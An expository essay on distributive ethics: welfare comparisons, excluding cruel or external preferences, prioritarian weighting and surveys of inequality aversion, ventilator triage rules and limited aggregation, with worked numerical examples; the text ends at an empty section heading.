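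Rough comparisons of welfare can rank some outcomes but not others. Suppose our best estimates of three people's welfare are A = (90, 5, 5), B = (30, 30, 30) and C = (29, 29, 1000), but a unit for one person might really be worth up to *k* times as much as a unit for another. C has a larger total than B for any *k* below 485, and a larger total than A for any *k* below about 16.7. A has a larger total than B only if *k* is below 1.2. If we think our comparisons could be wrong by a factor of two, a utilitarian can still be confident that C is best, but cannot say whether A is better than B. In that case, whoever chooses the scale decides how A and B rank, and owes the others an ethical reason for the choice, such as giving everyone an equal range or giving priority to people below a poverty line.

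## Should cruel, envious or meddling preferences be left out of the sum?

Even if everyone's welfare can be measured on one scale, we still have to decide which satisfactions to count. Suppose a public beating lowers the victim's welfare by 100 units and gives each of 200 spectators one unit of pleasure. The beating raises the total by 100, so the utilitarian sum ranks it above leaving the victim alone. Better measurement would not change this ranking, because the spectators really do enjoy the beating. As Goodin points out in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, we cannot tell from welfare numbers alone whether a person gained by being fed when starving or by indulging in sadism.

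Some utilitarians accept this result. Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, says that J. J. C. Smart insisted on counting all welfare, whatever its source. A utilitarian can add that rewarding cruelty encourages more of it, which lowers total welfare in the long run. Vallentyne agrees that this is often true but not always, and Goodin thinks it is not enough to rely on vicious preferences being uncommon. A theorist who wants to condemn the beating however many people would enjoy it needs a side-rule that removes the spectators' pleasure from the sum.

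Such a rule would also treat Sen's stories about the tax and the motorcyclist differently. If the pedestrian's enjoyment of the accident does not count, only the motorcyclist's loss remains, so the accident makes things worse. The poor person's gain from the tax has an innocent source, so it still counts in full.

### What the rules remove

Harsanyi sets out the best-known exclusion rule in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This would not stop the beating, because someone can meet all these conditions and still be a sadist. Harsanyi therefore also excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and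 malice". He argues that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. Sadists remain members of the moral community, and their other preferences still count.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects to a much wider class, which he calls external preferences. These are preferences about which goods and opportunities other people get. Suppose Carol would gain 10 from a hospital bed and Dan would gain 8, but three neighbours each want Dan to have it with a strength of 1. Adding the neighbours' preferences gives Dan the bed by 11 to 10. Carol loses the bed because of what the neighbours think she should have, whether they are fond of Dan or dislike her race. In a passage that Goodin quotes, Dworkin proposes protecting people's claim to equal concern and respect with rights that block the decisions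 external preferences are likely to produce. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, leaves all external preferences out of the social sum.

Goodin calls such rights output filters, because they block policies after the preferences behind them have been counted. He prefers input filters, which "launder" preferences by removing some of them before anyone adds them up. A right against beatings would save the victim, but the spectators' cruelty could still tip the choice between two legal punishments. An input filter would prevent that too. Goodin also argues that a state which gives weight to degrading preferences disrespects its citizens, even if it never acts on those preferences.

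*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999) gives an arithmetical reason for excluding some external preferences. In Ng's example, person 1 cares only about his own welfare, while person 2 cares about her own and gives person 1's half as much weight.

| Option | Welfare of 1 | Welfare of 2 | Total welfare | Preference of 1 | Preference of 2 | Total preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
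| *x* | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| *y* | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Adding up welfare favours *x*, but adding up preferences favours *y*, because person 1's welfare counts one and a half times in the preference total and person 2's only once. Person 2 prefers *x* even after taking person 1's welfare into account, yet her concern for him makes the preference total favour *y*.

Ng would leave out of the sum only the concern for others that goes beyond a person's own feelings. A mother's grief for her child lowers her own welfare, so including it is not double counting. To show that people have concern beyond their own feelings, Ng imagines a choice between two buttons. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell, and the other gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt plays no part, but most people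 would still choose the second button.

Double counting is a good reason to exclude this kind of concern, but it doesn't protect the victim of the beating. The spectators actually feel pleasure, and nobody else's welfare already includes it, so Ng's principle keeps it in the sum. Ng allows that practical difficulties and bad side effects may justify ignoring some feelings, but this repeats the long-run argument.

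### Disco or opera

Vallentyne uses an example to test the exclusion of suspect satisfactions, which he calls unauthorized welfare. Robert can play disco or opera for Maria, who likes only disco. He likes both equally, but he also enjoys making her listen to music she does not like. Full welfare includes this spiteful pleasure, and reconstructed welfare leaves it out.

| Option | Robert, full | Maria, full | Total, full | Robert, reconstructed | Maria, reconstructed | Total, reconstructed |
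|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In full welfare the options tie, because Robert gains exactly as much from spite as Maria loses. In reconstructed welfare, disco wins by 120 to 60. This seems right, since the only reason for opera was Robert's spite.

Vallentyne then gives Maria a meddlesome wish that Robert should listen to opera, strong enough to outweigh her dislike of the sound. Her full welfare is now 60 with disco and 70 with opera, while Robert's is still 60 with disco and 120 with opera, so both are better off with opera. But a rule that ignores spite and meddling still uses the old reconstructed numbers, so it picks disco by 120 to 60. Excluding preferences can therefore lead to a choice that everyone likes less than the alternative, a conflict related to the one Sen found between the Pareto principle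 and personal liberty.

Harsanyi could reply that the hostile parts of people's personalities should not count, even when everyone's hostile preferences agree. His theorem about adding utilities would still hold if its Pareto premise applied to corrected preferences instead of actual ones. Goodin stresses that laundering still counts some of everyone's preferences, so it excludes no one. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery: if we respect choices because we respect freedom, we have no reason to respect a choice to give it up. These replies are convincing when the suspect pleasure comes at someone's expense. They are less convincing in Maria's case, because she wants the opera, and a planner who insists on disco makes two people worse off and helps no one.

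Vallentyne proposes a compromise:

1. Find the options that would win on reconstructed welfare.
2. Rule out any option that gives someone less full welfare than every one of those winners would.
3. From what remains, choose the option with the highest total of full welfare.

In the original example, this rules out opera, so Maria gets 0 instead of 60. When Maria wants Robert to hear opera, opera stays available and wins by 190 to 120.

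The compromise can make choices inconsistent, as Vallentyne shows with three ways of dividing money among Robert, Maria and Sue. Each person cares only about how much more money they have than the poorest of the three. Their reconstructed welfare is just the money they receive.

| Amount | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert's money | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Maria's money | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Sue's money | 60 | 30 | 70 |
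| Total money | 180 | 130 | 150 |
| Robert's full welfare | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Maria's full welfare | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sue's full welfare | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total full welfare | 0 | 40 | 30 |

With all three options, *x* wins on money. But nobody has any full welfare in *x*, so it rules nothing out, and the compromise selects *y*. Without *x*, *z* wins on money. That rules out *y*, where Sue has 0 instead of 30, so the compromise selects *z*. Removing an option that would not have been selected therefore changes the choice, much as adding one did under relative utilitarianism. Vallentyne replies that the limit on what one person may lose for others should depend on what else is possible.

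This defence of the inconsistency is reasonable, but choosing *y* over *x* is harder to defend. That choice takes 20 from Maria and 30 from Sue and gives nothing to Robert. It counts as an improvement only because Robert and Maria enjoy having more than Sue. The compromise protects people from losing full welfare, but Sue, who cares only about status, has none to lose in *x*.

All these calculations also assume that there is one correct way to reconstruct a person's welfare. In the example, exactly 60 of Robert's 120 units are spite. But a runner's joy at winning may mix pride in a fast time with delight at a rival's defeat, and there may be no fact about how much each contributes. Vallentyne raises this difficulty and answers that each theory can specify its own procedure, which we should judge by the results of the whole theory. Sen and Williams add that removing malice from a consistent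 set of preferences may disrupt the scale used to measure them. If a theorist picks a procedure for its results and has no other reason for it, critics can again object that it is arbitrary.

### Where does the reason come from?

Sen and Williams argue that Harsanyi's exclusion rests on a moral judgement that no formal test can replace. Excluding every preference whose satisfaction frustrates someone else's would rule out ordinary competing preferences, such as those of two people who want the same job. Excluding every preference that refers negatively to other preferences would rule out many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy.

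Sympathy alone does not justify leaving out cruel preferences either. A spectator who felt everybody's desires equally would feel the sadist's frustration as well as the victim's pain. To ignore the frustration, the spectator must already think the sadist has no legitimate claim to what he wants, which is close to saying the victim has a right against him.

Goodin tries to justify leaving out such preferences by appealing to people's own preferences rather than to rights. Some people choose in ignorance of the facts, some are ashamed of a desire and wish they did not have it, and others would gladly stop meddling if everyone else did. Building on Hegel's discussion of master and slave, he argues that sadists enjoy humiliating people because people have a dignity that animals lack. If public policy treated human beings like dogs, kicking a man would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog.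 Sadists therefore have an implicit preference for policies that respect human dignity, and a government serves that preference by refusing their demands.

The argument is ingenious but does not cover every case. The spectators at the beating need most people's dignity to be recognised most of the time, but they can still make an exception for today's victim. Someone who enjoys causing pain and does not care about humiliation does not need anyone's dignity to be recognised. The argument from mutual forbearance is also incomplete, because a secure majority has little to fear from a minority's meddling. Goodin concedes that only moral principles can explain why majorities tolerate rules protecting such minorities. His argument that does cover every sadist is Harsanyi's appeal to human sympathy.

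Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that community-minded values became more important as discussion went on. This is evidence that public discussion weakens selfish preferences, but not cruel ones, and Goodin admits that it would not remove "principled malevolence". He suggests that legislatures forbid members to voice such motives in debate, although their votes could still reflect them.

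Excluding cruel preferences therefore requires a moral premise beyond the instruction to add up satisfactions. The premise can be much weaker than a full theory of rights, since it need only say that enjoying someone's suffering gives nobody a claim to have the suffering continue. But a utilitarian who accepts it has made a judgement about justice before adding anything up.

### Malice, envy and a sense of justice

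Suppose a bank pays its managers large bonuses after a public rescue, and a furious low-paid clerk wants the government to cancel the bonuses. The clerk may envy the managers, think the bonuses unfair, or both. Harsanyi's narrower rule excludes envy and resentment, so a planner who applies it has to work out what motivates the clerk. Harsanyi's essay gives no test for this. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, regrets that Nelson offered no clear criterion, and says a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward.

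Excluding all external preferences avoids the problem, because the clerk's wish is about other people's money whatever the motive. It removes the sense of justice along with the envy, but this is less damaging than it sounds. The belief that the bonuses are unfair is a claim about how society should rank outcomes, and a planner should assess it as an argument, since it does not become truer when more people hold it or hold it more strongly. The clerk's distress, however, is a feeling, and Ng complains that those who exclude all external preferences seem to exclude such feelings too. Ng's rule is therefore the best for this case because it includes the distress and leaves out the opinion, though it also includes the distress of an envious clerk.

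Sen and Williams see a further danger in correcting preferences for confused thinking. Many utilitarians regard rival moral views as confused. If they also discount every preference that comes from confusion, they will exclude every preference that arises from a non-utilitarian outlook, and people who disagree with the theory will lose their influence on the result.

### Wanting too little and wanting too much

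Hardship can lead people to want very little. Sen and Williams mention people who lack the courage to desire freedom under an oppressive regime, or whose experience and social conditioning keep them from desiring it. Suppose a girl who grew up expecting no schooling would get 2 units of satisfaction from a school place, and a boy who grew up expecting one would get 5. Maximizing the sum means giving the place to the boy, so the girl loses out because she has already been deprived.

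Informed preferences offer a partial remedy. Harsanyi thinks that if most people who have experienced a benefit value it highly, we can usually assume that someone with no interest in it would value it too if better informed. He makes an exception for people who cannot take full advantage of the benefit, such as those who lack the education to enjoy great literature. Applied mechanically, this exception would exclude the people whom deprivation has harmed most. But Harsanyi's discussion of caviar suggests a way around this problem. Someone who gets nothing from caviar because their palate is untrained may still have an informed preference for eating it with a trained one. We can likewise ask how much the girl would value schooling together with the abilities it would give her.

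But information does not always revive a desire. The girl may understand what school offers and still accept going without it. Harsanyi then has no grounds for a correction, because he holds that only a person's own informed preferences can define their interests. Ng's appeal to happiness does not help either if the girl is truly content. Raising her number would require a standard of what is good for people whether or not they want it, and Harsanyi doubts that anyone could justify imposing such a standard on someone who rejects it.

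The opposite problem is a taste so intense or demanding of resources that satisfying it takes a great deal from other people. In Vallentyne's example, Robert gets a welfare of 50 from Bach, 55 from Mozart and 60 from Beethoven, while Maria, a music maniac, gets 600, 500 and 550. Bach has the highest sum, with 650 against 610 for Beethoven. If we divide Maria's numbers by ten, Beethoven wins by 115 to 110. The order of her preferences isn't suspect, so this correction needs a standard for how much music ought to matter to someone. Theories that favour equal welfare have trouble with the reverse case, in which a person's welfare barely rises whatever they receive, so they are given almost everything.

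One possible standard is responsibility. Vallentyne suggests that a theory might accept a taste that comes from biology or early childhood but correct one that a person developed by conscious choice. This would protect the claims of someone whose illness requires expensive food and discount those of someone who deliberately learned to dislike cheap wine. But a man who grew up in luxury did not choose his expensive tastes any more than the girl chose her modest ones, so a test based only on where tastes come from would not reduce his claim.

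To treat the two differently, we have to say what each could fairly expect. Sen and Williams report Dworkin's argument that comparing how well people's lives go overall requires asking what they could reasonably regret, which already involves ideas of fairness. A theorist who corrects for expensive tastes in this way therefore needs a view of fair shares to produce the numbers that are added up to decide who should get what.

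## How much more should a gain count when it goes to someone worse off?

Even if a utilitarian sum includes only innocent satisfactions, it gives a gain the same value whoever receives it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a family with one healthy child and one seriously ill child that must choose where to live. In Derek Parfit's numerical version, the healthy child would have a welfare of 25 in a suburb and the ill child 9. In the city, where the ill child could get treatment, the healthy child would have 20 and the ill child 10. The suburb has the higher total, by 34 to 30, but many parents would choose the city.

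Prioritarianism holds that a gain of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, so it can justify choosing the city. Parfit compared the view to breathing at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, the ill child's gain matters more because that child is badly off, regardless of how well off the other child is.

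### From the sum to leximin

Prioritarians transform each person's welfare with a curve that always rises but keeps getting flatter, and then add up the results. The best-known curve comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on income inequality. It gives a person with welfare *u* a score of *u*¹⁻ᵍ / (1 − *g*), where *g* measures aversion to inequality. When *g* is 1, the score is the logarithm of *u* instead, because the formula would divide by zero.

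We then multiply a small gain to someone at welfare level *u* by a welfare weight of 1/*u*ᵍ before adding it to other people's gains. If one person has half the welfare of another, a small gain to the first counts 2ᵍ times as much. The table applies the formula to the three outcomes from the start, A = (90, 5, 5), B = (30, 30, 30) and C = (29, 29, 1000), and gives the welfare level that would be as good as each outcome if everyone had it.

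| *g* | Weight at 30 relative to 60 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.3 | 30 | 352.7 | C, A, B |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 30 | 199.7 | C, B, A |
| 1 | 2 | 13.1 | 30 | 94.4 | C, B, A |
| 2 | 4 | 7.3 | 30 | 42.9 | C, B, A |
| 5 | 32 | 5.5 | 30 | 32.1 | C, B, A |
| 15 | 32,768 | 5.1 | 30 | 29.9 | B, C, A |

At *g* = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum. B ranks above A once *g* passes about 0.14, and C ranks above B until *g* reaches about 13. Every value in between gives the order that many people want, so a prioritarian does not have to tune the formula to get it. But this range is so wide that agreeing on the order does little to settle how much more a gain to someone worse off should count. At the low end, a gain to someone at 30 counts 1.1 times as much as a gain to someone at 60, and at the high end about 8,000 times as much. Nagel's family should move to the city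 only if *g* is above about 1.9.

As *g* grows, the formula approaches leximin. Whenever leximin ranks one outcome above another, a large enough *g* produces the same ranking, but no single value works for every pair. If the two worse-off people in C had 29.9 instead of 29, C would stay ahead of B until *g* was about 122.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates why few theorists adopt leximin. Darsh and a group of other people have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches, which make him slightly worse off than the others. A treatment could either cure everyone else of the illness or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Leximin favours treating the headaches, however many people the treatment could cure. Any finite *g* avoids this result. But as Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *On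 the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, it also lets trivial gains to enough of the best-off outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person.

### Can anything fix the amount of priority?

The general form of the rule is not arbitrary, because it follows from five principles: strong Pareto, anonymity, strict Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity. Continuity here means that sufficiently small changes in welfare never overturn a strict preference. A ranking that satisfies all five must order outcomes by adding up each person's welfare after transforming it by a curve that rises but flattens. The unweighted sum of welfare fails the strict Pigou-Dalton principle, and leximin fails continuity.

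Another popular method, which weights people by their rank, fails separability because its ranking of two options can depend on the welfare of someone the choice does not affect. Suppose it multiplies the lowest of three welfare levels by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. If the unaffected person is at 70, levels of 54 and 90 for the other two rank above levels of 50 and 100, by 392 to 390. If the unaffected person is at 10, the order reverses, with totals of 228 and 230.

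If we add the principle that multiplying everybody's welfare by the same number should not change the ranking, only Atkinson's curve remains. The theorist then has to choose just *g*.

Matthew Adler, a leading defender of prioritarianism, argues that *g* should be above zero. He treats each person as having a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, the better-off person loses exactly as much as the worse-off person gains. If the strength of a claim depends at all on how well off the person is, the worse-off person has the stronger claim.

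A utilitarian can deny that people's levels affect the strength of their claims, and hold that in any conflict between two people, the one with more at stake has the stronger claim. This principle leads back to the sum. So Adler's argument shows that even a slight concern for people's levels is enough to reject the sum, but it cannot persuade someone who has no such concern. It also does not settle the size of *g*. Parfit accepted this and wrote that to decide how much priority to give, "we must simply use our judgement".

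In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2021) show that judgements about small differences can commit a prioritarian to extreme judgements about large ones. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 49.1 and Bob has 50, and we can raise either Ann to 50 or Bob to 51. Helping Ann seems reasonable, because it makes them equal and adds only a tenth of a unit less to total welfare than helping Bob would. But a prioritarian who would make the same choice at every level of welfare must value each unit of welfare at less than 0.9 times the unit just below it.

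If the first unit above 50 is worth 1, the next is worth less than 0.9, the one after that less than 0.81, and so on. Even an endless series of these units adds up to less than 10. The eight units just below 50 are together worth more than 13, so no gain to Bob, however large, could justify leaving Ann at 42 when she could be at 50.

Under Atkinson's formula, the choice depends on how well off people are, because a fixed gap counts for less when everyone is better off. But the formula has much the same problem. It favours Ann in the original choice only if *g* is above about 5.5, and then no gain to Bob could make up for leaving Ann at 42.

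Nebel and Stefánsson find every solution unpalatable, including returning to the utilitarian sum. However, the judgement about Ann's 0.9 units seems much easier to give up than the one about unlimited gains. They suggest a measure in which a unit is a year of very happy life. On that measure, Ann and Bob each already have about fifty units, and it is hardly unjust to give Bob one more year instead of giving Ann 0.9. Someone who accepts this has a reason to keep *g* well below 5.5.

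The same test shows that choosing the city in Nagel's case has a consequence some prioritarians may reject. When *g* is above 1, there is a limit to how much one person's gains can be worth, however large they are. At 1.9, the value needed to favour the city, two people at 30 are better than one at 13 and another at any level. A prioritarian who finds this too extreme has to send the family to the suburb or use a different curve. Comparing cases in this way does not produce an exact value of *g*, but it makes the choice of *g* less arbitrary than judging each case separately.

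### Where does zero lie?

Atkinson's formula also depends on what level of welfare counts as zero. If we add 100 to everybody's welfare, A becomes (190, 105, 105) and B becomes (130, 130, 130). With *g* at 0.5, the formula originally ranked B above A, but now it ranks A slightly higher. B now overtakes A when *g* is about 0.6, instead of 0.14. Two theorists who agree on *g* and on the size of every gain and loss can therefore still disagree about A and B if they set zero at different levels.

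If we set zero at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, as seems natural, the formula breaks down for any lives worse than that, because a negative number has no real square root or logarithm. When *g* is 1 or more, the formula also makes an outcome infinitely bad if even one person is at zero. A different curve, −*e*⁻ᵇᵘ, works for negative numbers and gives the same ranking wherever we put zero. But doubling everyone's numbers can change its ranking, so a theorist who uses it to avoid choosing a zero must instead choose *b* to suit the size of the unit, and that choice matters as much.

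The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all, a doubt related to the dispute over Harsanyi's numbers. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare becomes a utilitarian if we relabel those square roots as "welfare".

Adler replies that the two scales differ on a matter of fact. On the original scale, a rise from 1 to 4 is smaller than a rise from 16 to 25, and on the new scale they are equal. We should measure welfare with whichever scale is independently plausible, not adjust it to fit a moral ranking we have already chosen.

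This is a good reply if we have an independent way to compare gains, but it is weaker for anyone who shares Greaves's view of how welfare gets its scale. Either way, a value of *g* means nothing until we specify the scale.

### What do people choose when asked?

If philosophers cannot fix *g*, a government might ask the public. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults, using the standard 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction. They set the value of helping someone move from 2 to 3 at 100 points, and respondents then rated each higher step between 0 and 100.

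The median rating was 80 for a move from 4 to 5, 60 for a move from 7 to 8, and 49 for a move from 9 to 10. The best-fitting value of *g* was 0.48, which is close to adding up square roots. Layard and Oparina illustrate the effect with two policies that cost the same. One moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and the other moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. With the public's weights, the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000, even though the second helps more people.

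Twenty-one percent of respondents said the questions made no sense at all to them, and their answers imply a *g* of about −0.1. Among the 27 percent who said the questions made complete sense, *g* was 0.61. Layard and Oparina suggest that the overall figure may therefore understate the public's aversion to inequality. That is plausible, but respondents with more education also found the questions clearer, so giving more weight to people who understood the questions would give educated people a larger say.

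The value also varied between groups. It was 0.55 for people under 35, 0.36 for those 55 and over, and 0.14 for people who rated their own lives 10 out of 10. A government that uses the median answer is settling a disagreement between citizens, some of whom stand to gain or lose from the result.

Another survey found much stronger aversion to inequality. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 UK adults to choose between two policies as if they were policymakers. One policy gave everyone the same life satisfaction, and the other made some people better off and others worse off. The chance of losing under the unequal policy started at one in two and was lowered each time a participant refused it, down to one in a million. Participants were asked to imagine that the policy would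 affect them too, without knowing whether they would win or lose.

In choices that did not involve death, 87 percent of participants were averse to inequality, and the typical participant gave a loss about four times the weight of an equal gain. Political views made no detectable difference. Layard and Oparina compare the two surveys by setting the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. A move from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own results, but only about 2 to 13 in Cooper and colleagues' results. Atkinson's formula reproduces Cooper and colleagues' figures when *g* is roughly 1.8 to 3.3.

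Part of the difference may come from how people handle small probabilities. If participants treat a one-in-a-million chance as much larger, they will refuse gambles for reasons unrelated to fairness. Cooper and colleagues calculated that their median participant would accept a life satisfaction of about 5.7 for everyone in place of the UK's actual distribution, which averages 7.45. Correcting for this bias shrank the largest sacrifice they found from almost 1.8 points to about 0.7.

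But dislike of risk cannot be the whole explanation, because 73 percent of participants were more cautious when choosing for society than for themselves. The ratings in Layard and Oparina's survey have a different weakness, since someone who rates one step 100 and another 50 has not agreed to give up one of the first for two of the second.

Earlier studies of income, which Layard and Oparina summarise, show a similar split. When researchers ask whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one, *g* is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between a richer society and a more equal one, *g* ranges from 1 to over 3. These numbers do not measure priority alone, since an extra pound may do less for a rich person's welfare than for a poor person's.

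Results thus differ much more between methods than between most groups of people. Nagel's family should stay in the suburb if *g* is 0.48, but move to the city for almost any value in the range from the gambles. Both methods rank C above B and B above A. Surveys therefore support some priority for the worse off, but a government cannot use them to determine how much until someone decides which kind of question reveals what people value.

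### Rules that change in a crisis

Perhaps the right amount of priority for the worse off depends on the circumstances. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster many switch to those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a flu pandemic, for example, made saving the most lives the primary goal.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows that such a switch can easily be self-contradictory. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 0.2 and 0.6. The ventilator would multiply either patient's chance by 1.5.

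| Who gets the ventilator | Weaker patient's chance | Stronger patient's chance | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker patient | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Stronger patient | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

A utilitarian maximises the average and treats the stronger patient, so welfare is 0.55. A planner who follows Rawls's concern for the worst-off maximises the lowest chance and treats the weaker patient, so welfare, measured by that chance, is 0.30. Suppose the hospital's policy is to be utilitarian in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and Rawlsian otherwise. If it acts as a utilitarian, welfare is 0.55, so there is no crisis and the policy requires it to be Rawlsian. But if it acts as a Rawlsian, welfare is 0.30, so there is a crisis and the policy requires it to be utilitarian. The same contradiction arises for any threshold between 0.30 and 0.55.

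Echenique and colleagues remove the contradiction by letting the rule change gradually and requiring it to agree with its own result. In the simplest version, an outcome's welfare *v* is a mixture of the average and the lowest chance, and the weight on the lowest chance is *v* itself:

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest

As *v* rises, the left side grows and the right side does not, so exactly one value solves the equation: the average divided by (1 + average − lowest). Treating the weaker patient scores 0.45/1.15, or about 0.391, and treating the stronger patient scores 0.55/1.35, or about 0.407, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. If the weaker patient's chance without a ventilator were above 0.24 instead of 0.2, the weaker patient would get it.

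The principle behind this rule is increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must still be better after everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion, but it need not be after everyone's welfare grows in the same proportion. Atkinson's formula cannot make inequality aversion rise with welfare, because proportional changes never affect its rankings. It favours the stronger patient whenever *g* is below 1 and the weaker patient whenever *g* is above 1, however healthy or sick both patients are.

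Echenique and colleagues also study the opposite principle, decreasing inequality aversion. It says that if we prefer an unequal outcome to an equal one, we must still prefer it when everyone's welfare grows in the same proportion. In their example, we might prefer two people to have $50,000 each rather than $95,000 and $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. But if every income doubled, we might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. Governments sometimes appear to follow this principle. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, for instance, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students.

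A fixed rule can recommend different policies when the facts change, so these examples do not show that anyone's values change in a crisis. Echenique and colleagues apply their rule to a whole population in which a ventilator doubles the survival chance of weak patients from 0.1 to 0.2 and of strong patients from 0.5 to 1. With enough ventilators for 60 percent of patients, their rule puts the weak first if they make up less than 20 percent of the population. A fixed rule that always gives equal weight to the average and the lowest chance does the same below 25 percent. If there are too few ventilators for all the weak patients, someone stays at 0.1 whatever the hospital does, so even this fixed rule favours the strong.

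The repair also leaves an arbitrary choice, because the principle does not require the weight on the lowest chance to equal *v*. If we use the square root of *v* instead, which also rises from 0 to 1, treating the weaker patient scores 0.36 and treating the stronger patient about 0.345, so the ventilator goes to the weaker patient. A hospital would have to defend its choice between these two curves to whichever patient it left untreated.

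The repaired rule also violates separability. Suppose the ventilator cannot help a third patient. In the simplest version, the stronger patient gets the ventilator if the third patient's chance of survival is 0.4, but the weaker patient gets it if that chance is 0.6. Defenders of crisis standards could accept this, since those standards are supposed to respond to the state of the whole community. It is still hard to explain to the weaker patient why the third patient's poor health is a reason to withhold treatment.

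*Eclectic Distributional Ethics* (Roemer 2004) instead sets thresholds for each individual's welfare. As Echenique and colleagues describe this approach, fixed levels of welfare, such as those that mark a "tolerable death" or a "worthwhile life", determine when triage may override priority for the worse off. A hospital could apply this idea by suspending that priority when a patient would have less than a 0.35 chance of survival even with treatment. The weaker patient would reach only 0.30, so the hospital could give the ventilator to the stronger one, whatever the third patient's condition.

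This approach avoids the circle because nobody has to know society's overall welfare before choosing the rule that measures it. But a patient who would reach 0.34 loses priority while one who would reach 0.36 keeps it, and someone has to draw the line between them using reasons from outside the theory. A hospital could give medical and ethical reasons for putting the line near a particular level, but would find it much harder to justify the exact number to a patient just below it.

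## Can many small gains outweigh one person's large loss?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) describes a case in which electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, the staff would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Waiting would not make his injury worse, but the shocks would continue. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, sees a similar issue in expensive drugs for rare diseases, which help a few patients greatly at a small cost to everyone else.

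Utilitarianism conflicts with Scanlon's view once the audience is large enough. Suppose Jones loses 1,000 units of welfare from an hour of shocks, and each viewer loses 0.001 from missing fifteen minutes. Rescuing him at once is then better only if there are fewer than a million viewers. Prioritarianism raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If each unit counts ten times as much for Jones as for a viewer, making him wait is better once the audience passes ten million.

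The same arithmetic affects health policy. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, describe an ailment so mild that it removes a thousandth of the value of each healthy year from age 20 to 80, so curing one person gains 0.06 of a healthy year. If we simply add up healthy years, 1,000 cures are worth as much as saving a 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived in good health to 80. A Norwegian committee proposed counting gains three times as heavily for people with large health burdens as for people with small ones, which would raise the number of cures to 3,000.

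### Counting only relevant claims

Many philosophers want to block these results without going as far as leximin. They add a side-rule: a smaller gain counts only if it is large enough to be relevant to the larger gain it competes with. Philosophers call this limited aggregation. Luptakova and Voorhoeve set out a version that Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014:

1. Give each person a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it.
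2. Ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. Add up the remaining claims, weighted by their strength, and help the side with the larger total.

Under this rule, enough people facing paraplegia can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with toenail fungus can.

A defender of the cut-off needs a reason for it that does not depend on the verdicts it produces. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) lists several. Voorhoeve's original test is based on what people may do for themselves. It would be wrong to save your own finger rather than a stranger's life, so the loss of a finger is irrelevant when a life is at stake. Frances Kamm argues that even considering the finger would disrespect the dying person. Voorhoeve's test gives the rule a moral basis but not an exact cut-off, because people disagree about how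 much of their own health they may put ahead of a stranger's life.

Other philosophers instead give any gain below a certain level of welfare absolute priority over every gain above it, and add up gains only among people on the same side of that level. The Netherlands has adopted a limit of this general kind. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, its health institute will judge a treatment cost-effective at up to €80,000 per healthy year gained for the most severe illnesses, and up to €20,000 for much milder ones. Patients who lose less than a tenth of a healthy year per year to an illness have no claim on public money that could instead pay for life-saving treatment.

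### A contradiction from four modest principles

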